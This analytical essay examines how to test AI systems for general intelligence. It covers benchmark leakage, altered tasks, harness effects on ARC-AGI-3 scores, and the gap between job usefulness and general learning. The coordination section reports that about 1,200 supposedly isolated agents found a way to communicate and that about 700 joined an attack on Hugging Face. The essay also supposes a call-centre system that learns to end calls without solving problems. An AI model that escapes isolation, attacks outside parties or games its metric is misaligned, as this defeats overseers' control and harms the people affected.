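A good score on new tasks can still come from memorised methods. A pupil who has memorised 200 standard methods can solve many new mathematics problems by choosing the right one, but will be stuck when a problem needs a different method. Testers need further checks to tell such a pupil from one who can find new methods.

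### Five checks

| Check | What it helps to rule out | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Use tasks written after training | Stored answers | The score falls on new tasks that people find no harder |
| Alter familiar tasks | Routines that work only for the usual version | The system answers the original question, or fails after a change that should matter little |
| Search the training data for near-copies | Practice on almost the same tasks | The search finds matches, and the system does well mainly on tasks that have them |
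| Remove task-specific help | Knowledge supplied by the builders of the harness | The score collapses without the help, or on a task it doesn't fit |
| Compare the practice used | Skill that took an enormous amount of practice | The system needed far more experience than the people it is compared with |

### Fresh tasks

New tasks may be harder than old ones, so testers should give both sets to people too. If a system gets 90% on 200 old tasks and 72% on 200 new ones, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. If people do equally well on both sets, the system probably did better on the old tasks because it had seen them or very similar ones.

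A new task can still be familiar to a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised the challenge. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included years of discussion of the original, so much of the strategy may have been familiar.

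It is also hard to keep a test secret once a company's model has taken it. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to retain none of the data. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. It normally doesn't let models search the web, because a search could put private tasks online. It also releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year.

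ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so training should raise those scores most. If the gap between the two scores narrows over time, models may have begun to overfit to the semi-private tasks too, becoming good at those particular tasks rather than at solving new ones.

This comparison works only if testers know which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given conflicting answers for ARC-AGI-3. Its testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, but its paper on the benchmark says the private games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The model could have scored higher on the public games because it had practiced on them, because they are easier, or by chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

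### Altered tasks

In a well-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in familiar school arithmetic problems. Some versions also included a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190 because size doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Across the models tested, irrelevant details lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

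Those models are old, and newer ones may well count the kiwis correctly, but the experiment is still a good example of how to alter a task. The calculation stays the same, so the change should hardly affect a person who understands the problem. The type of mistake suggests that the model was following a pattern that requires using every number.

Newer evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder compared the model's results on Witness and ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. But on Witness it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

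The individual games are more informative than the average. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits a model trained on data from the same genre of games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning.

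Both explanations could be partly right, since practice on puzzle games may improve reasoning about puzzle games in particular. Witness is also weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because its games differ from one another in many ways at once and outsiders can't inspect them. A better test would be to take one game the model plays well, change a single rule, and measure how many extra moves the model and a group of people each need.

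### Near-copies in the training data

A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This finds exact copies, but misses a translated question or the same puzzle with different colours. For games, the developer would have to look for shared rules, which takes much more work. Outsiders usually can't search the training data because developers rarely publish it, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test or something similar.

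ARC Prize (2025) found one such sign in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the older ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and its instructions didn't mention colours. Gemini still referred to the digits by their colours in the published puzzles, such as green for 3. It had evidently trained on material about ARC, though this doesn't show that it had seen the private puzzles.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes a related problem called knowledge-dependent overfitting. A model that can reason may do well on a private puzzle because it knows the published ones thoroughly, even if it has never seen that puzzle or a close copy, so a search for copies would not reveal the problem. How much this matters depends on what the score is being used to claim. A system that can solve any ARC-like puzzle has learned something more general than a list of answers, but it may still fail at a new kind of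 task.

If a model was developed after a benchmark became public, its score may also reflect training on similar tasks. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have paid people to label useful moves, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles, and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction. This wouldn't require copying any of the benchmark's games. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so this is only a plausible account.

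### Separating the system's work from its developers'

Chollet's 2019 paper also distinguishes a situation that is new to the system from one that is new to its developers as well. A delivery robot may open a gate it has never encountered because its programmers anticipated that type of latch and wrote a routine for it. Observers who credit the robot with working out the latch mistake the programmers' foresight for the robot's intelligence.

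ARC Prize bars harnesses that contain strategies for its games from the official leaderboard. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on the game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The comparison covers only two games, but it shows that a high score can depend entirely on a harness that doesn't help with a different game.

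A system may also write programs to help itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Astra got its knowledge of the game by exploring, so these programs are better evidence of learning than the handmade strategy was. But they still gave Astra an advantage over the people in ARC Prize's tests, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

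Removing a harness doesn't remove preparation that is already in the model's weights. If a developer guesses that a test will involve hidden rules, it can generate 10,000 games with hidden rules and train the model on them. The model then needs no special harness, but part of its score still comes from the developer's foresight. A comparison of practice should therefore count practice during training as well as during the test.

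The developer could report how many similar games the model trained on and test a version from before that training. If the earlier version needs 60 moves to learn a level and the final version needs 20, practice accounts for much of the difference. The final version would still be learning, just as people who have played many video games learn new ones faster. But a fair comparison would then be with experienced players, and ARC Prize recruited members of the public without regard to puzzle-solving experience.

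### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both scores.

With the Standard harness, Astra selects what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation. OpenAI designed these two features. ARC Prize documents both harnesses in its public testing code but doesn't identify who wrote the code that connects OpenAI's features to the games.

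OpenAI had argued for such a test in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

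Astra's results at each reasoning setting show how much the harness matters:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The famous pair of scores differ by 37 points, but they come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. When both harnesses use the high setting, the gap is 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. If the "none" setting produces no hidden reasoning, the adapter would have none to preserve, so most of its gain at that setting would have to come from how it handles the rest of the conversation.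 ARC Prize doesn't give separate scores for the two features, so we can't confirm this from the table.

News reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. Likewise, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's analysis gives this result for the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

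The 99.9% score is the relevant one for judging a product's usefulness, if the product includes the same features. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so a customer has little reason to care how Astra would do without them. These features also made Astra cheaper to run, as the 99.9% run cost $18,817, about $7,300 less than the 62.7% run. A customer would still need other evidence that Astra could do office work.

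ARC Prize gives more weight to the Standard harness when judging how well a model learns. This harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Managing one's own notes is arguably part of learning, and Astra was worse at it than you would expect from its adapter score.

OpenAI responds that the Standard harness discards reasoning from earlier moves, which the model needs in order to learn. OpenAI trains its models to retain their reasoning, and human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet also accepts general settings of this kind but objects to harnesses built for a particular benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about the games, so whatever Astra remembers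 about a level's rules is something it worked out while playing.

OpenAI's argument is convincing if the claim is about a complete system, because Astra with its adapter learned the semi-private games almost perfectly, and the adapter didn't teach it any of their rules. If the claim is about Astra with only a basic interface and its own notes, the relevant score is 62.7%. Neither score measures how much Astra practiced on similar games during training, because changing the harness doesn't change the weights.

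The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2, without identifying the harness. These are apparently adapter scores, since the listed results for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal gives. Quoting them as measures of the models alone would therefore overstate the models' performance on the Standard harness.

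### The case that language models are already general

Some researchers think that language models were generally intelligent before any of these scores existed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig point to the range of topics, tasks and languages that the leading models could already handle, and to their use of images and sound as well as text. They also emphasise that a model can do tasks its developers didn't train it for, by following instructions or learning from a few examples in its context. They compare the models to ENIAC, an early electronic computer that was slow and awkward to use but still general-purpose.

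Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, human-like inner workings or mastery of every field, which no person has. Their evidence includes a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and solutions to new, unpublished mathematics problems. They also cite transfer from training on computer code, which improves models' reasoning in other areas. And they note that people credit each other with intelligence on the basis of behaviour.

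The Turing test result is weak evidence of learning, because training on vast numbers of conversations gives a model a lot of practice at sounding human. The unpublished problems are better evidence, since the model can't have memorized their answers. The transfer from code is closest to the definition of technical AGI, although it happens during training, with data the developers chose.

Chollet made the most relevant published reply in 2019, before either article appeared. He argued that skill doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough prior knowledge or training data. A model could be good at thousands of tasks because its training covered them, so adding more familiar exams to the list wouldn't settle the argument. Training coverage doesn't fully explain the models' breadth, though, since users constantly make requests that no developer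 foresaw.

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 strongly supported Chollet. In March 2026, a month after the *Nature* article, the best model scored only 0.5%. Judging by OpenAI's experiment with Sol, the harness probably caused part of that failure. It probably didn't cause all of it, because even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games in July.

Astra's scores make Chollet's reply less persuasive than it was in March. Defenders of the reply can still say that newer models may have practised on many similar games, and Ning's results for Opus 5 make that a serious possibility. Chen and his co-authors could answer that people have priors too, so a fair test would need tasks for which neither people nor models have had much relevant practice.

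People would still disagree about the standard for AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim Astra meets this definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count a model as general if it has enough breadth and can take on new tasks from instructions, even if it learns much less efficiently than a person. By their standard, the systems that scored near zero in March were already general, despite this weakness.

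## Why the two kinds of AGI can come apart

A high score that comes from heavy preparation is poor evidence of technical AGI, but an employer may not care how a system was prepared if the preparation covered the job. A system could therefore be functional AGI without being technical AGI. The reverse is also conceivable, since a system could learn unfamiliar things easily and still be too ignorant, careless or expensive to employ.

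### Coverage and practice

Suppose a tax adviser answers 1,000 questions a year, and 970 of them resemble questions that others have already answered in writing. A model trained on those answers could handle most of the 970 without learning anything new, and the firm could pass the other 30 to a person.

Such coverage works best when the job is done in the usual way. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, why coding agents had been little help with his latest project, a compact program for building a chatbot. Karpathy said the agents were good at standard code that appears often on the internet. But he had written his own routine for synchronising eight graphics processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Those agents are now old, and newer ones may keep an unusual design,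 but the episode still illustrates how a model's familiarity with common practice can hinder it when a job departs from that practice.

Developers can also let a model practise the job. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a forum post that quotes him, describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that researchers often take ideas for such environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on.

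Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. But an employer who only needed competition problems solved would be happy with either. To reach functional AGI with models like the first student, developers would have to give them enough practice at all of a knowledge worker's important duties.

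Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so it suits tasks that people can score. Catalini, Hui and Wu (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026) go further and argue that any task people can reduce to a metric can be automated, however prestigious it is. But a metric can miss part of what matters. If a call centre rewards short calls, a system can learn to get customers off the phone without solving their problems.

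### A team of specialists against an all-rounder

Miessler's example of 319 models depends on specialists making up for each other's weaknesses. The economic model by Imas and colleagues shows how this could work. In it, competence is the harmonic mean of two skills, so a coder with 9 for coding and 1 for writing scores only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. For a team, the formula first averages each skill across the members. The coder and the writer average 5 for coding and 5 for writing, so together their competence is

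2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5

An AI that scores 4 on each skill has a competence of 4. It easily beats the coder and the writer when each works alone, but loses to the two working together. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage *mosaic intelligence*. A tester who compared the AI with one employee at a time might conclude that it could replace both, even though the firm would get worse work.

The same arithmetic applies to software. A model that scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, paired with one that scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing, would also have a combined competence of 5. The pair would beat the general model, which scores 4, without either specialist having to learn the other's skill.

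The advantage doesn't automatically grow with the number of specialists. With three skills and three specialists, each scoring 9 in a different skill and 1 in the other two, the average for every skill is 11/3, or about 3.7. The all-rounder with 4 for everything now scores higher, because the formula averages in every specialist's weak skills, as if the coding model had to do some of the writing. An orchestrator that sends each piece of work only to the right specialist would avoid this problem.

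*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind. A small general model receives a question, such as how to evaluate a new drug, and splits it into parts for a legal model and a biochemistry model. The specialists then reconcile their findings. Developers can replace one specialist without retraining the others, and only the specialists needed for a question use energy. Belova and colleagues expect that a growing library of specialists could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary.

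That is a plausible route to functional AGI, but some work won't fit any of the specialists. If a client asks about a kind of contract that no model covers, the orchestrator can send the question to the nearest specialist or report that it has no suitable one. To cover that kind of contract, the existing models have to learn about it or somebody has to build a new model.

Even familiar work can be hard to divide among models. The documentation for a program should explain why the program doesn't use the obvious design, and the writing model can't include the reason unless the coding model records it and passes it on. Any two models might need to share details like this, and 319 models form 50,721 pairs. A central orchestrator reduces the number of connections to 319, but every important detail then has to pass through it.

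### What poor coordination costs

Imas and colleagues give each agent a separate score for coordination. In their worked example, the output per worker of a team with *m* members is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the team's competence and *c* its average coordination. The middle term represents the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. When *c* is below 1, the last term gets smaller as the team grows, because members spend more of their attention on each other. The best team size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. Imas and colleagues allow fractional sizes, and for an AI with 4 for each skill the formula gives:

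| Team | Competence | Coordination | Best size | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders and writers | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.80 | 7.75 | 12.2 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

If a person and an AI copy cost the same, the human team is the better choice until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Above that, the AI team is better, even though the AI is less competent. When coordination reaches that level in the paper's simulation, all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once, because every firm that employs only people becomes uncompetitive. Imas and colleagues stress that they chose the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. But the example shows that testing individual skills isn't enough to tell whether a team of AI agents could replace a team of people.

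Evidence from several studies suggests that AI agents still coordinate badly. In work by Cemri and co-authors (2025), systems of several language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Agents worked at cross-purposes, lost information when handing work over and didn't check results properly. Kim and co-authors (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks with steps that depend on each other. Groups without any coordination amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. In Toby Ord's 2026 experiments, extra agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

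The failure rates from Cemri and co-authors are the weakest evidence here, because a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks. The result from Kim and co-authors is more useful because it concerns the effect of adding agents, but it comes from 2025 models. More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that agents trained together easily end up working separately instead of dividing the work. He credits coordination among agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

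Imas and colleagues also mention the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. This is an odd example of bad coordination, because many of the agents cooperated quite effectively on something nobody had asked them to do. That could be worse for an employer than agents who get in each other's way.

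Imas and colleagues think AI agents might eventually coordinate better than people. Copies of one model have identical weights, and one copy can give another its entire working record instead of a summary. These advantages are greatest for copies, but copies also have the same weaknesses. Two copies of the coding model average 9 and 1, the same as one copy. A team of different specialists covers more skills but doesn't share weights, so Miessler's 319 different models would be harder to coordinate than copies of one model.

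### Fitting the job to the system

Employers can also change the job to suit the system. Karpathy expects call centres to be among the first to do this, because the calls are similar, fairly short and entirely digital. He imagines AI agents taking 80% of the calls and passing the rest to people, who might each also supervise five agents.

An AI that takes 80% of a call centre's calls removes less than 80% of the work if the remaining calls take longer. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls are routine and take a person 10 minutes each, while the other 20 are difficult and take 25 minutes each. The difficult calls then account for 500 of the 1,300 minutes, so a centre with 100 employees would still need about 38 of them, plus some time for supervision. Karpathy would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, since he expects some companies to cut too many people and rehire.

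In this example, about 60 posts disappear although the AI can't do any one employee's whole job. Miessler would say that the effect on those workers is what matters. But it would be false to say that the system can replace a typical call-centre employee from 2022, because that employee also took the difficult calls. The system can take over routine calls in a redesigned call centre that still employs 38 people.

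Other jobs are harder to divide. Karpathy says Geoffrey Hinton was wrong to predict that AI would replace radiologists, even though computers became very good at recognising what is in medical images. He describes radiology as a messy job that also involves dealing with patients.

### Who learns when developers retrain a model

Suppose a government changes its sales tax, and an accounting product handles the new rules correctly a month later. To its customers, the product appears to have learned. But the developer's tax experts may have read the guidance, worked out how it applied to awkward cases, and written 5,000 examples that engineers then used to train the model. In that case, the model needed thousands of examples to learn what the experts learned from a few pages.

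A developer and its model can together cope with a wide range of changes, so they resemble a general learner, even if the model alone does not. This difference doesn't matter to a customer whose contract includes the updates, but what the developer's experts worked out can't count as evidence that the model itself is a technical AGI.

Catalini and colleagues describe a *Codifier's Curse*, in which experienced professionals help train their replacements by turning what they know into training data. They combine this with another problem, the *Missing Junior Loop*. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will gain the expertise needed to check it.

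If both effects are strong, a functional AGI that depends on human experts could gradually reduce the supply of experts it needs for updates. Accountants who retired in 2040 might have no successors who can interpret the next tax reform. This argument is theoretical, and firms could pay a small number of people to train as experts. One expert can also supply examples for every copy of the model. But a system that can learn the new rules itself wouldn't need human experts to keep it up to date.

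To find out who is learning, a tester could record who noticed that the rules had changed, who worked out the right response, who prepared the examples and who decided that the new version was good enough. If people did all four, the result is evidence of a good support service. The product learned if it did all four itself from the published guidance, even by retraining its own model.

### The argument from learning on the job

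The main objection to functional AGI without technical AGI is that employees are valuable mostly because they learn. Patel (2025) argues this from his own experience of spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, but his main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

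In Patel's view, users can teach a language model only by writing instructions for its next attempt. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who has to play well after only reading them. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

He accepted that a model can learn during a session. When he rewrote its bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. A coding agent sometimes undid an improvement they had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

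Sutskever says that "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. The superintelligence he has in mind resembles a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. It would learn a job as a new employee does. This is a proposal for what to build, and it doesn't rule out a system that does a job in some other way.

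Karpathy compares an agent to an intern nobody would hire yet. One reason is that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". He suspects that people transfer some of the day's experience into the brain's equivalent of weights during sleep, and he says language models have no such stage. But he also lists weak computer use, limited handling of images and sound, and insufficient intelligence. By his account, a model that learned on the job could still be a bad intern because of these other weaknesses.

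Patel's forecasts imply that a good deal of office work doesn't require human-like learning. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In December 2025, he expected continual learning to arrive gradually and perhaps take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level.

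### Replies to the argument

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler (2025) thinks Patel wasn't using the tools properly. Chatbots already had memory and personalisation features, and users had many other ways to keep context between sessions. Miessler attributes Patel's complaint to inexperience, since he himself and most people he knows in AI use the tools for 100 hours every week or two.

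Miessler's argument answers Patel's complaint about lost preferences better than the one about skill. A model can read in a file that Patel dislikes long introductions, but Patel had already considered written instructions, and his saxophone example is about skills that are hard to write down. The 2026 experiments on agents with notes or saved histories support a position between Miessler's and Patel's, since experience often helped but sometimes interfered with later work. Miessler also concedes that AI couldn't yet fully replace a high-end video editor, which is one of the jobs Patel cares about.

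In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, he never has to work it out again, whereas a company that trains a person has to start over when that person leaves. His reply supports functional AGI without showing that the AI has learned much, because in his account Mowshowitz himself works out how to make the AI do the task.

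Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's essay that reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn at work. An employee notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. Greenblatt says current AI is worse at judging its own results and learns less from each experience, but he considers these differences of degree. He also thinks AI fails for other reasons on most useful tasks, such as getting confused. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expects ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough.

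Another commenter, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a gradual transition in which the developer trains the model on recent work every week, then every day, with more and more of the data coming from real jobs. The commenter gives even odds that AI will learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, because AI that automates research should speed up the search for better methods.

### How fast the job changes

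Whether regular retraining is good enough depends on how quickly the job changes. Suppose a fraction *r* of what the worker needs to know goes out of date every month. The developer releases a new model every *T* months, and each release reflects the job as it was *d* months earlier. Averaged over time, the share of the model's knowledge that is out of date is

1 − e^(−*rd*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*)

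| Job knowledge that goes out of date each month | Yearly release, three months behind | Monthly release, half a month behind | Weekly release, a week behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 16% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 9.5% | 3.7% |

A model that is updated only once a year might be able to replace a payroll clerk whose rules seldom change, especially if it can also look up current tax rates. It would be far too out of date for a job at a new company that changes its products and prices every month. Even a human employee who needs three days to learn about each change would be out of date on about 1% of the fastest-changing job.

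The table assumes that each release covers every change, which is realistic only for knowledge that many customers share, such as new tax law. If retraining costs $1 million and 10,000 firms need the update, it costs $100 per firm. If only one firm needs it, that firm pays the full $1 million. A client's dislike of phone calls, for example, may matter to only one firm, and most of what Patel's editors learned was specific in this way.

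Separate training for each firm could solve this, but only if the model can learn from a few examples. Suppose it needs 1,000 corrections to learn a manager's taste, and the manager makes five a week. It would take nearly four years to learn what a good human assistant might learn in a month. Retraining the model every night would hardly help, because the manager would still make only five corrections a week.

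Patel's objection is therefore convincing for jobs that depend on a lot of local, fast-changing knowledge that is hard to write down, but much weaker for stable jobs that are similar in every firm. In December 2025 he argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make practice on simulated tasks pointless, or they won't, and AGI isn't imminent. He leaves out the possibility that practice and regular updates are enough for many jobs. He is right that people don't have to rehearse with every program they might use, but that is only a reason to doubt that the models are technical AGI.

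Learning on the job is also narrower than general learning. A bookkeeper has to learn about new clients and new software, but not marine biology. A system that learned as well as a person within bookkeeping but badly elsewhere could replace bookkeepers without being technical AGI. The gap between functional and technical AGI narrows as a system has to replace workers in more occupations with less help from developers. A product that could enter any office job, learn it from a few corrections and keep up with changes by itself would have most of what technical AGI requires.

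### Whether technical AGI brings functional AGI

Miessler says that if technical AGI came first, functional AGI would follow "as a bonus". That depends on which of his definitions applies. A system that met his 2026 standard of matching any human at most cognitive tasks could do most knowledge work almost by definition, though it might cost too much. But one that met only his looser 2025 definition could be useless as an employee for quite a while.

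Sutskever's brilliant 15-year-old can learn in general, but is no use to a firm that needs an actuary on Monday. Most adults are also general learners who can't do an actuary's work. Karpathy would like to separate learning from knowledge deliberately. He wants a *cognitive core*, a model that keeps its methods for solving problems but loses most of the facts it memorised, because he thinks those facts make models rely too much on their training data. He would keep some basic knowledge so that the model doesn't have to look things up all the time.

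A model's lack of job-specific knowledge may be temporary. Patel argues that if copies of a model learned different jobs and combined what they learned, one model could soon be able to do every job in the economy. Miessler's bonus would then arrive after a training period. The copies would still need access to the jobs, and employers would have to tolerate their early mistakes, which they might do for drafting letters but not for approving loans.

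Learning quickly also doesn't guarantee reliability. A person can understand bookkeeping after a week and still make too many mistakes to do it for a living. A test of learning might measure how much practice a system needs to get 90% of entries right, while the job requires 99.5%. A system that learns quickly but stops improving at 95% would do very well on the test and still be too inaccurate for the job.

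Running costs can keep a firm from replacing an employee even when the system does good work. Suppose teaching a system a job costs $60,000 in computing and supervision, and an employee does that job for $6,000 a month. If the trained system costs $4,000 a month to run, the firm needs 30 months to recover the teaching cost. If 20 copies can share what the first one learned, the teaching cost falls to $3,000 per copy, and the firm recovers it in six weeks. But if the system costs $7,000 a month to run, the firm never recovers the teaching cost.

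Greenblatt gives a reason to expect early human-like learners to be expensive. He estimates that a person's brain does about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use about 10²⁷ to train a model, which is about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a system could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with no more computation than a brain uses, existing computers would already be enough for vastly superhuman AI. Greenblatt concludes that AI must either learn less from each example or need more computation to learn as much. The brain estimate is very uncertain, so we can't use this argument to predict the price of a particular system.

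Technical AGI would therefore make functional AGI more likely without guaranteeing it. Miessler's claim is a reasonable prediction about what companies would do with a general learner, because they would have strong reasons to train it and reduce its cost.

### Small networks that solve ARC puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung presented in October 2025, has only about 7 million weights. It repeatedly improves a proposed answer, and it solved about 45% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Neither it nor the 76-million-weight network on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard could draft an email. Small networks like these might seem to show that a system can be technical AGI without being able to do any office work.

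These networks learn from much less data than language models do, and they show that some skill at finding hidden rules doesn't require knowledge of the world. But their training is specialised. The Tiny Recursive Model trains on many altered versions of the puzzles, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. This builds in knowledge of which changes leave a rule the same, which a person would have to bring to the puzzle or work out. The training also includes the solved example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers the model has to find.

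Whether a small network is a general learner depends on the range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. The network may learn tasks on coloured grids quite efficiently, but if the scope also includes conversations, spreadsheets and laboratory work, it can't accept most of the tasks as input. It isn't a general learner, so it can't be an example of technical AGI that doesn't bring about functional AGI.

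The learning method is arguably more general than any network trained with it. Jolicoeur-Martineau used nearly the same method to train separate networks for Sudoku and for finding paths through mazes. But a person chose the data and the format for each kind of puzzle, and the network trained on mazes didn't become better at Sudoku. A stronger claim to generality would need one network that learned Sudoku, then mazes, and as a result needed less practice to learn a third kind of puzzle.

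Small ARC solvers show that a system can score well on a test of learning without being useful at work. On such a test, a network that could not do a knowledge worker's job can outscore language models with far broader knowledge, which is a reason not to treat any single benchmark as a test of technical AGI.

### Four possible results

A system can pass either a job trial or a broad test of learning on unfamiliar tasks while failing the other, or it can pass or fail both. The most useful next test depends on both results.

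| | Passes the test of learning | Fails the test of learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the job trial** | It may be both kinds of AGI. Change the job's rules and software during a new trial, without help from the developer, and try it in occupations it hasn't practised. | It may be functional AGI only. Stop all updates and measure how long its work stays acceptable. Then allow updates, and record what people had to learn to provide them. |
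| **Fails the job trial** | It may be technical AGI only. Give it the training period and documents a new employee would get, then measure its errors and running costs again. | Neither kind has been shown. Check that it had suitable tools and access. If it did, test which separate tasks it can take over and how much checking they need. |
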